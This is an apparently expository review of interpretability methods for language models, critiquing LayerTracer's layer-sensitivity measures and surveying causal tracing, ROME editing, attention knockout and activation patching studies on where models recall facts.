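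Yang and colleagues caution that they chose tasks with clearly distinct steps, which makes a clean pattern more likely. They also tested 69 realistic instructions, hiding only the constraints on the answer. As the mask began at later layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compliance with the required output format rose sharply between layers 17 and 20, while compliance on tone and required content rose smoothly.

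### LayerTracer's two measures

LayerTracer takes its word pairs from the same source as the antonym task above and lists the same four task categories, although its designers cite neither of these studies. Its current definitions come from the second version, which Wu and colleagues published in May 2026 as *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*.

The first measure applies the logit lens. It takes the token that the model finally ranks first, whether or not that token is correct, and records its probability $\pi_l$ after each layer $l$. The change from one layer to the next is

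$$\mathrm{Ratio}(l) = \frac{|\pi_l - \pi_{l-1}|}{\pi_l + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-6}$$

The "task particle" is the set of layers where this ratio is greater than zero. Wu and colleagues interpret it as the zone where the model consolidates and executes the task.

Suppose that the answer's probability over six layers is as follows:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
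| Probability of the answer | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Ratio | – | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Every layer after the first belongs to the task particle, including layer 6, where the probability falls. In practice almost any layer will qualify, because two computed probabilities are hardly ever exactly equal. Membership therefore doesn't show where task knowledge sits, and any conclusion about depth has to come from the sizes of the ratios, which are also hard to interpret. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 gives the same ratio as a rise from 0.30 to 0.60, although the second adds 300 times as much probability and makes the answer clearly the most likely one.

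For extremely small probabilities, the constant $\epsilon$ instead shrinks the score. Doubling a probability from $10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-8}$ scores only 0.01, because $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator. Shallow layers will therefore look inactive, whatever they compute, if the lens gives the answer almost no probability there.

The second measure tests sensitivity. After layer $l$, LayerTracer sets the hidden states of the context to zero and leaves the query alone. If $c_i$ is 0 at every context position and 1 at every query position, the altered hidden state at position $i$ is

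$$\tilde{h}_{l,i} = c_i\, h_{l,i}$$

The remaining layers run on these altered states and produce an output distribution $Q(l)$. LayerTracer compares it with the undisturbed output $P$, and then takes the relative change between adjacent layers:

$$\mathrm{JS}(l) = \mathrm{JS}\big(P \,\|\, Q(l)\big), \qquad \Delta\mathrm{JS}(l) = \left|\frac{\mathrm{JS}(l) - \mathrm{JS}(l-1)}{\mathrm{JS}(l-1) + \epsilon}\right|$$

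Wu and colleagues use $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$, not JS, as their sensitivity score. The two can give opposite rankings. Take six consecutive layers of a deeper model:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JS | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| ΔJS | – | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Blanking the context does the most damage after layer 2 and the least after layer 6, yet layer 6 has the highest $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$. If blanking changed a model's output drastically but equally at every layer, $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ would be zero throughout and the model would appear perfectly stable.

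The score also has a limit for falls but not for rises. A fall can never score above 1, because JS cannot drop below zero, but if JS rises from 0.001 to 0.1 on one prompt, $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ is about 99. Wu and colleagues average the scores over groups of 50 prompts, so this prompt alone would add about 2 to its group's average, while a group in which JS fell on every prompt could average at most 1.

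### How the definitions changed

The first version, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerTracer*, appeared in April and measured something else under similar names.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Task particle | One layer: the first large rise in the answer's probability | Every layer where the probability changes |
| Disturbance | Masking and noise on one layer's attention output | Zeros at the context positions after one layer |
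| Sensitivity | JS, with the maximum marking the "vulnerable layer" | Relative change in JS between adjacent layers |
| Deep layers | Sensitive | Stable |
| Advice | In small models, freeze both ends and train the middle | Freeze the deep half and train the shallow half |

Even the first version alone gave two definitions of the task particle. The text describes the layer where the probability "first rises significantly", while the formula selects the layer with the largest ratio (without the absolute value in this version). In the example above, the formula selects layer 4, which seems sensible. But if the probability had risen from 0.000001 to 0.0001 at an earlier layer, that layer would have scored 0.99 and been selected, even though the answer would still have been very improbable.

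Wu and colleagues masked a layer's attention output to imitate what happens when training changes that layer. In Qwen3-0.6B, sensitivity was U-shaped across the layers, with shallow and deep layers more sensitive than the middle. The profiles of the 8B and 14B models were flatter, but their deep layers remained sensitive, which Wu and colleagues attributed to those layers' closeness to the output.

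The second version blanks the context instead, scores the relative change, and describes the deep layers of the same three models as stable. This need not be a contradiction, because damaging a late layer's computation can easily change the output even when removing the examples at that depth does not. Calling a layer "sensitive" is therefore not very informative unless the disturbance and the score are also given.

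Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, as the second version correctly states. The first version also reversed this ratio and included an explanation for the reversed one.

### Findings on Qwen3

For the second version, Wu and colleagues built 500 short prompts from AntSynNET, a dataset of antonym and synonym pairs, and ran them on the base models Qwen3-0.6B, 8B and 14B. They split the prompts into ten groups of 50 and plotted the results as heatmaps with one row per group and one column per layer. In all three models, the large relative shifts in the answer's probability occurred in deep layers, while $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ fluctuated most in shallow ones. The qualitative pattern was the same when they computed the JS divergence over the 50 most probable tokens instead of a smaller set. From this pattern they derived the rule to train shallow layers and freeze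 deep ones, and they tested it in training experiments.

The probability shifts are concentrated in deep layers, which fits what Lei and Cooper saw with the logit lens, where an answer became visible only in late layers, after a probe could already decode it. The model may still begin working on the task earlier, because the lens shows an answer only once it is in the output format. Wu and colleagues also keep only the ten most probable tokens at each layer when they analyze the target token, which could make the contrast between shallow and deep layers look sharper. If a missing target counts as zero, every shallow layer where it ranks eleventh or lower would show no activity, and its entry into the top ten would look like an abrupt start.

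A second analysis in the same paper gives the shallow finding less support than the heatmaps suggest. To find out where a model should be split into a trainable and a frozen part, Wu and colleagues normalised both measures for Qwen3-0.6B and computed a score for a split after layer $b$. With the terms regrouped, it is

$$S(b) = \big(\overline{LS}_{\text{shallow}} - \overline{LS}_{\text{deep}}\big) + \big(\overline{TP}_{\text{deep}} - \overline{TP}_{\text{shallow}}\big)$$

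where $LS$ is the sensitivity score $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$, $TP$ is the ratio from the first measure, and the bars denote averages over the layers on each side of the split. The score was 0.004 for a split after layer 9, 0.138 after layer 14 and 0.392 after layer 19.

Wu and colleagues emphasise that all three values are positive, but the first is practically zero. If the probability shifts are larger in the deep part, which is their main finding, the second bracket is positive and the first bracket can be at most 0.004. On average, the first nine layers were therefore no more sensitive than the rest of the model. This agrees with a remark in the same analysis that sensitivity is concentrated in "shallow and middle layers". In this model, the last third of the stack stands out more than the beginning.

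### The Nemotron model

To show that the pattern does not depend on the transformer design, Wu and colleagues ran the same analysis on a model they call Nemotron-12B-Base, which they describe as a "Mamba-based non-Transformer architecture". They again found probability shifts in the deep layers and fluctuations in the shallow ones, and concluded that the pattern is universal.

The name most likely refers to Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2-Base. The technical report *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a hybrid with 62 layers: 28 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feed-forward layers and 6 self-attention layers spread evenly through the stack. NVIDIA's model card lists the architecture as "Mamba2-Transformer Hybrid". The six attention layers may be the ones that matter when a prompt contains examples. In Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy on a dictionary task jumped at a single attention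 layer. The Nemotron result therefore extends LayerTracer to a hybrid, but it doesn't establish whether a model without attention would show the same pattern.

NVIDIA counts each feed-forward network as a separate layer, whereas a Qwen3 layer contains both attention and a feed-forward network. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, and NVIDIA's linear layers have no bias terms, so a context position set to zero before the layer is still zero after it. Blanking the context just before or just after such a layer therefore gives exactly the same output. If LayerTracer followed NVIDIA's numbering, $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ would be zero at 28 of the 62 layers, whatever those layers had learned.

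### The answer is in the context

Wu and colleagues list ten representative prompts in their appendix. One is "Example:hot->Cold, big-Small; Query:cold->". The expected continuation is "Hot", which already appears in the example as "hot". In the other nine prompts, the query also reverses the first pair, as in "fast->Slow" followed by "slow->".

The context in these prompts supplies the task (give the antonym), the format (capitalise it) and the answer itself. Zeroing the context removes all three at once, so a change in the output does not show which one the model was missing. The JS divergence can't separate them either. It ignores meaning, so losing only the capital letter could raise it as much as getting the antonym wrong. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the two kinds of answer separately.

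A prompt such as "hot->Cold, big->Small; Query:early->" would be a better test, because the model would have to take "late" from its weights. But blanking the context would still not reveal where in the weights the word is stored, because it leaves every weight in place and cuts off only information that arrived with the prompt. Suppose a model has learned from the examples by layer 15 that it should give antonyms, and retrieves "late" at layer 25. Blanking the context after layer 16 would then have no effect, because the query has already received what it needed from the examples, and LayerTracer would classify everything deeper as stable. Yet the retrieval takes place in those deeper layers, and a careless update to layer 25 could destroy it.

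*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), which traces how Gemma-2 2B learns from examples, points to the same kind of transfer. It finds that higher layers combine the representations of the individual examples to identify the task. After that, the original positions contribute little more.

Part of the stability is also guaranteed, even in a model with random weights. No attention remains after the last layer to carry anything from the context to the final position, so $\mathrm{JS}(N)$ is exactly zero in a model with $N$ layers. Only the layer at which the raw profile approaches zero is informative about the model.

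This method can identify a layer after which the model no longer needs the context positions. If JS is close to zero when the context is blanked after layer 16, the model's next-token prediction on these prompts did not depend on anything still held at those positions. That conclusion is fairly secure, because zeroing the positions is a drastic change and it barely changed the prediction. A large JS is more ambiguous, since the model may have lost information it needed, or the zeros may have disrupted it in some other way. The method needs only hidden states, so it applies to hybrids as well as to transformers.

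### What zeros do to a model

Zeroing and attention masking both hide the context, and they are more similar than their formulas suggest. Context tokens come first in the prompt, so in a transformer they can attend only to one another. If the model has no bias terms, context tokens zeroed at one layer therefore stay at zero in every later layer, which hides the context from then on.

The two methods affect the attention weights differently. A zero hidden state gives a zero key and therefore an attention score of 0, which softmax still converts to a positive weight. Suppose there are 20 blanked context tokens and 4 query tokens, and each query token has a score of 1. Before normalization, each blanked token has a weight of $e^0 = 1$ and each query token has a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the query tokens together receive $10.9 / 30.9$, or 35 percent, of the attention. The other 65 percent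 goes to the blanked tokens, which contribute nothing to the output. With a mask of $-\infty$, the query tokens would receive all of the attention. Zeroing therefore shrinks what the head passes on about the query, even though it leaves the query's hidden states unchanged.

The first token of the prompt causes a more specific problem. In many models, attention heads place much of their weight on it whatever the token is, a pattern called an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these sinks to one early layer, where the first token's hidden state suddenly becomes very large and points in nearly the same direction for every input. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) prevented this growth in LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward network added to that token, after which no sink formed in any layer.

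LayerTracer's prompts begin with the context, so blanking the context also removes the attention sink at the first token. Moving the intervention from just before the growth layer to several layers after it changes how many layers operate with a sink, which could cause fluctuations in the shallow part of the profile that are unrelated to antonyms. Leaving the first token intact would be an easy way to control for this.

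Zeros are a poor stand-in for "no information" when researchers disable part of a model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeros are typically unlike anything a network has encountered, unless its training randomly skipped layers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends two alternatives that keep the model closer to its usual states. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the output from a different input. Both remove what varies between inputs and preserve what the inputs share. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zeros for its main experiments, then repeated the experiments with averages to check that using zeros had not produced the results.

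For LayerTracer, resampling would replace the hidden states of "hot->Cold" with those from a prompt of the same length and format, for example one whose examples are synonyms. The first token and the punctuation would keep roughly their normal states, and only the task and the words would change. The researcher could then see whether the output moves away from "Hot" and whether it moves towards the correct answer to the other prompt.

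## Swapping activations to find where facts are recalled

Blanking a hidden state tests whether a model needs the information in it, and activation patching can test whether that information is enough to restore the correct answer. A researcher damages the input so that the model fails, then puts back one hidden state from the undamaged run and checks whether the answer returns. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this method, which they call causal tracing, to look for stored facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall these facts. Later researchers have disputed how much this result shows about where facts are stored, and whether it holds for newer models.

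### Three runs of one prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should complete with "Seattle". The Space Needle is the subject, and the tokenizer of the model GPT-J splits it into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". Causal tracing runs this prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every hidden state. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
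2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens and leaves the other tokens alone. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the subject has the same noise, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state at one token $i$ after one layer $l$ with the saved clean version. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability it brings back:

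$$\mathrm{IE}(i,l) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Here $o$ is the correct answer and the star marks the corrupted input. If restoring one state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.50, its indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54 percent of the probability the noise had removed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps the indirect effects across the whole model. The procedure also works on models without attention, such as Mamba.

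Some cells of the map have large effects for trivial reasons. Restoring the final hidden state at the last token always restores the answer, because the model computes its output from that state. If the subject is a single token, restoring its embedding simply removes the noise. The informative cells lie between these two. Even there, a large effect shows only that the state carries enough information to help recover the answer. Any earlier layer may have supplied that information, because the hidden state is a running sum.

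### The middle-layer result

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the hidden state at the last subject token after layer 15 (counting from 0) recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring late layers at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect, as expected so close to the output.

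To separate the effects of attention and the feed-forward networks, Meng and colleagues restored their outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output usually had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the best window centred on layer 17, while attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention was more important at the last token of the prompt.

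A further experiment gives better evidence that feed-forward networks help recall facts. Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state at the last subject token but "severed" the feed-forward networks there, holding their outputs to their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer then no longer helped, although restoring a higher layer still did. Severing attention did not have this effect. The early hidden states therefore seem to help because later feed-forward networks process them.

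From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer feed-forward networks take in a representation of the subject and add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact.

They tested the idea by editing weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second feed-forward matrix $W$ of one layer as a memory that maps a key, the pattern for a subject, to a value containing the subject's properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the key $k_*$ for "Space Needle", searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

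$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ now gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes the keys that the layer normally receives, and including it keeps the change to other associations small.

After an edit with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.8 percent of 10,000 questions. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer achieved 99.6 percent, so this score alone can't confirm the theory. Meng and colleagues put more weight on a harder test, where ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without changing answers about other subjects. The alternatives achieved only one of the two.

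### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing finds hidden states that can restore an answer, but it does not show how information moves between tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this movement in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* using attention knockout. They set selected attention scores to $-\infty$, as in the earlier experiments that hid examples from a translation model, but they blocked only the connections from the last token to chosen positions, and only in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J.

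The experiment used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. For example, it completed "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), reduced the probability by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The last token thus receives information about the relation before the critical information about the subject.

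Geva and colleagues then examined what information the subject's hidden state contains when attention passes it to the last token. They applied the logit lens at the last subject token, took the 50 most probable tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens after layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose with depth to nearly 50 percent. Zeroing the feed-forward outputs of ten early layers at that position reduced the share by about 88 percent, while zeroing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent.

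The subject's hidden state therefore holds many attributes, and the model still has to select the right one. In 68.2 percent of the prompts, the attention output of at least one layer at the last token ranked the model's final answer first, compared with 31.3 percent for feed-forward outputs. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention did more than copy a finished answer. When Geva and colleagues supplied attention with subject states from earlier layers, before most attributes had accumulated, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

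In the resulting account, early feed-forward networks add attributes to the subject's hidden state, information about the relation passes to the last token, and attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute from the subject.

On this account, a fact is stored in more than one place. In 30 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head linked the subject to the attribute, so some of the association may sit in the upper attention layers. The evidence is approximate, because Geva and colleagues measured both attributes and extraction with the output projection, which is unreliable in early layers. Blocking attention in a window of layers also does not stop information that had already moved between the tokens in earlier layers.

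Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, found the most important neurons in even deeper layers. They scored each neuron at the last token by how much its output raised the log probability of the answer. In Llama-7B, setting the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 21.5 to 9.2 percent. The neurons that contributed directly to answers were all in deep layers, while shallow and middle layers contained feed-forward neurons that helped activate them.

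This need not contradict Meng and colleagues, who found their middle-layer site at a different token, the end of the subject. The neuron score also uses the output projection, so it favours layers that write in the output format. The results even depend on whether neurons are scored by the increase in probability or in log probability. In Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found the top neurons in layers 23 to 31 using probability, and in layers 17 to 31 using log probability.

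### Tracing results do not predict edits

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should help us choose the layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to insert a false answer at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28 in turn (counting from 1). For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with a rewrite score:

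$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

A score of 1 means the edit raised the probability of the false answer as far as possible. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside that range, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing identified the right layer to edit, these facts should have been harder to change at layer 6.

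They were not. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions and computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in edit success that a regression explains. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer improved the prediction very little, even when they changed the editing goal to resemble causal tracing more closely:

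| Goal of the edit | Method | $R^2$, layer only | $R^2$, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Insert a false answer, tested on rephrased prompts | ROME | 0.279 | 0.303 |
| Erase the true answer | ROME | 0.857 | 0.858 |
| Strengthen the true answer | ROME | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Produce the true answer from a noisy subject | Fine-tuning, five layers | 0.634 | 0.666 |

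The last row matches causal tracing most closely because both use the same input and target. Tracing also had its best result there, but it explained only another 3.2 percent of the variation.

The first row is less decisive than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 0.947 probably reflects the gap between the last layer and the rest. Layer choice also mattered much less when Hase and colleagues tested rephrased prompts, and it explained only about 1 percent of the variation in how well an edit left similar subjects unchanged.

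The main conclusion holds despite these problems, because the other tests had more room for improvement and tracing still added almost nothing. The result was much the same with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, a wider restoration window, and a localization method that sets clean states to zero. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so we can't attribute the failure simply to facts being spread over the whole model.

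### What a successful edit shows

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from others. Suppose the middle layers together add 6 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit to layer 5 adds 10 to the score for "Paris". If later layers carry the addition forward, the model answers "Paris", even though all the weights that produced "Seattle" are still there. The edit shows that layer 5 can control the answer, but not that it stored the original fact.

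Even an edit that erases a fact may not act where the fact is stored. It can lower the score for "Seattle" by subtracting from it at another layer, without removing the original association. A successful edit at a layer with a weak tracing effect therefore does not refute causal tracing as a map of where information is present, nor does one at a layer with a strong effect confirm that the fact is stored there.

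In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edits to a model's internal representations at a given set of locations. In their example, optimal edits at random locations could change behaviour as effectively as training the full model. They concluded that successful local edits provide "little to no evidence" that the behaviour is encoded there. This weakens ROME as evidence for the middle-layer theory, since a good edit may show only that the editing method is powerful.

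Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token and of early-to-middle feed-forward outputs at that token. ROME works better on average when it uses that token than when it uses another. In their view, tracing identifies where a forward pass carries factual information, which is a separate question from where to intervene.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) partly defends localization by judging edits on how well they last. It distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that convert it into the output format. The formatting components are easy to find because they affect the output directly, but edits to them can fail when a different prompt format draws on the same knowledge by another route. Edits at the lookup stage were more robust to new formats and to attempts to retrain the old answer. This robustness is a better test of where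 a fact is stored than an immediate change in the answer, and it suggests that some localization methods are more useful than others. It does not show that causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit.

### Other transformer families

The early experiments used GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, testing each on 100 facts it had answered correctly. They restored attention and feed-forward outputs at the last subject token. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early feed-forward networks had the largest effects. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models derived from them, early attention layers had especially large effects. Choe and colleagues concluded that these models store facts differently.

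Their severing experiment did not agree. They restored a hidden state but kept one part, attention or the feed-forward network, at its corrupted values in the layers where its effects were most concentrated. The table gives the resulting fall in the average indirect effect:

| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
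| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

By this measure, all four models relied mainly on feed-forward networks. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention because information can bypass a severed attention layer. They therefore ran a knockout experiment, setting the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. Blocking early attention this way substantially impaired the Qwen-based models.

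The knockout also measured success differently, by counting how many of the model's 50 most probable tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. A token could count as a success without being the correct answer, so this experiment measured access to related words more than recall of a particular fact. The similarity cutoff was somewhat arbitrary, since "art" and "painting" passed while "movie" and "cinema" narrowly failed. The usual doubts about zeroing also apply. The knockout shows that early attention matters in Qwen, but not whether attention stores the facts.

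Early attention may be prominent because it assembles names. The model has to combine "Space" and "Needle" before it can retrieve the landmark's location. Choe and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens, but early attention remained prominent in the two Qwen-based models. They also compared feed-forward width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size. None of these consistently separated the models with strong early attention from the others, so training may matter as much as architecture.

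A model's family is also an imperfect guide to which components it depends on. In the knockout experiment, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention, whereas LLaMA-3.1-8B depended on early feed-forward networks. Restoring attention outputs in GPT-2 Large had a substantial effect. The DeepSeek models in the comparison are Qwen or LLaMA models with further training, and the LLaMA-based one behaved much like LLaMA, so they are not an independent fourth family.

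The early attention effect in Qwen is probably real, but the claim that it matters more than the feed-forward networks has held up less well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including Qwen and Dream, a model that fills in masked tokens and started from Qwen's weights. Qwen and Dream both had an additional early attention effect. In all four models, however, the main early site was in the feed-forward networks at the last subject token, and a knockout of these networks supported this.

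The broader pattern of an early site at the subject and a late site near the answer is more consistent. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both sites in every language model it tested, with both attention and feed-forward networks contributing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the original tracing experiment on Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10 for editing, because the effects of severing the feed-forward networks and severing attention differed most there.

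Identifying a single best layer is harder. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studied models that have several feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer and use only some of them for each token. In Mixtral, one of these models, an initial search selected layer 19, but layer 21 scored slightly higher on new facts (0.496 against 0.457). The paper treats layer 19 as part of a broader band. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) similarly found that many neighbouring layers of Pythia-12B could restore "Seattle", with no clear trend among them. Five smaller Pythia models gave no usable result because they assigned almost no probability to "Seattle" even without noise.

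### How the set-up changes the map

The noise has to damage the prediction enough for a restoration to make a measurable difference. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. At one standard deviation, the total damage was too small to compare individual states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the result is very sensitive to the noise level, and that a model can still give the correct answer when the noise is slightly below the original level.

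Replacing the subject with another real one avoids the unnatural embeddings that noise can produce. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses 145 pairs of factual prompts, in which each prompt serves as the corrupted version of the other. The replacement also determines what the experiment can detect. If a researcher replaces Angela Merkel with Joe Biden, components that distinguish the two will show an effect, but a component that encodes "political leader" will not, because its contribution is the same in both runs. Noise can also remove this shared information, so the two methods may identify different components in the same model. Other corruptions, such as misspellings, likewise affect what an experiment can detect.

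Pairs of prompts also allow a different score, the difference between the logits of the correct and the incorrect answer. This can change the apparent importance of a layer. Suppose "Seattle" and "Paris" are the only possible answers, and the corrupted run gives "Seattle" a logit 4 below that of "Paris":

| | Logit difference | Probability of "Seattle" | Gain in logits | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
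| Corrupted run | −4 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Restore layer A | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Restore layer B | 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.48 |

Layer A contributes half as much as layer B in logits but only about a fifth as much in probability, so when many layers each contribute modestly, probabilities can make all of them look unimportant. Averaging raw probabilities over facts has a related problem, because a fact with a clean probability of 0.9 can show a much larger effect than one with 0.1. Hase and colleagues therefore divided each effect by the total loss in probability for that fact.

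A layer profile taken only at the last subject token can also miss the token that matters most. When Meng and colleagues traced a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", presumably because it already suggests Microsoft. In a prompt about Madame de Montesson's place of death, the title "Madame" had the main effect.

Restoring several layers at once can shift the layer where the score peaks. With the ten-layer window that Hase and colleagues tested, the score for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the score for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage unrelated to what it stores. When they used smaller windows, more of the peaks moved towards the first and last layers.

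### When no single layer restores the answer

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied patching to mathematical errors instead of factual recall. They made 677 pairs of school-level word problems by changing the characters' names or the format of numbers, for example writing "$5" as "5 dollars". The correct answer stayed the same, but the three models they tested often solved the original and failed on the variant. For 60 such failures per model, the researchers copied hidden states from the successful run into the failed run, one layer at a time, at the positions where the prompts differed. They also set the attention or feed-forward output of individual layers to zero and counted how many failures at least one such deletion corrected.

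| Model | Fixed by patching | Fixed by deleting attention | Fixed by deleting a feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 | – | 46 of 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

The Llama-3 comparison leaves out attention, where recovery was also high. Han and colleagues conclude that Llama-3's failures pass through a few layers, while those of Mistral and Qwen spread through redundant pathways.

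The zero for Qwen is difficult to explain this way. If two versions of a problem have the same number of tokens, copying the embeddings at every position where they differ turns one prompt into the other, so the model must produce the correct answer again. Patching after the first few layers should often work too, because little information about the difference has reached the other positions by then. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" can also shift all later tokens, and copying states by position number would then insert states from the wrong words. A patch may therefore fail because the tokens are misaligned, rather than because the error is distributed.

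Some of the deletions may have corrected answers by chance. Qwen has 28 layers, so deleting one attention or feed-forward output at a time gave 56 tries at correcting each failure. If the model was close to choosing the right answer, an arbitrary disturbance might have been enough. Applying the same deletions to problems the model solved correctly, and counting how many became wrong, would indicate how often such a disturbance changes the answer.

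Knowing where a failure occurred also did little to help repair it. Han and colleagues fine-tuned layers 3 to 5 of Llama-3, which their analysis had identified as targets, and corrected 25 of 222 failures. Adding a fixed correction vector to the hidden states corrected 27. The best repair rates were 7.2 percent for Qwen and 5.2 percent for Mistral, so the models ranked in roughly the same order as in the patching results. No permanent change to Llama-3 came close to the 72 percent of sampled failures that copying the right hidden state for one problem had corrected.

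## Following a disturbance through the layers

Masking, zeroing and patching all alter a model at one layer and measure the effect at the output. Each later layer can enlarge or shrink the change, so a layer's score depends partly on how many layers come after it.

### Growth from layer to layer

Suppose we add a small disturbance $\delta_l$ to the hidden states after layer $l$. The residual stream carries it forward unchanged, and the next layer adds its own response to it. For a small disturbance, this response is roughly linear:

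$$\delta_{l+1} \approx (I + J_{l+1})\,\delta_l$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream. The Jacobian $J_{l+1}$ is a table of derivatives, which gives the change in each entry of the layer's contribution when an entry of its input changes. Over all the remaining layers, the factors multiply:

$$\delta_L \approx (I + J_L)(I + J_{L-1}) \cdots (I + J_{l+1})\,\delta_l$$

If each layer of a 32-layer model lengthens a disturbance by 10 percent, a disturbance introduced after layer 2 passes through 30 more layers and grows by a factor of $1.1^{30} \approx 17$. One introduced after layer 27 passes through only five more and grows by a factor of $1.1^5 \approx 1.6$. If both start at the same size, the first ends up almost 11 times as large as the second.

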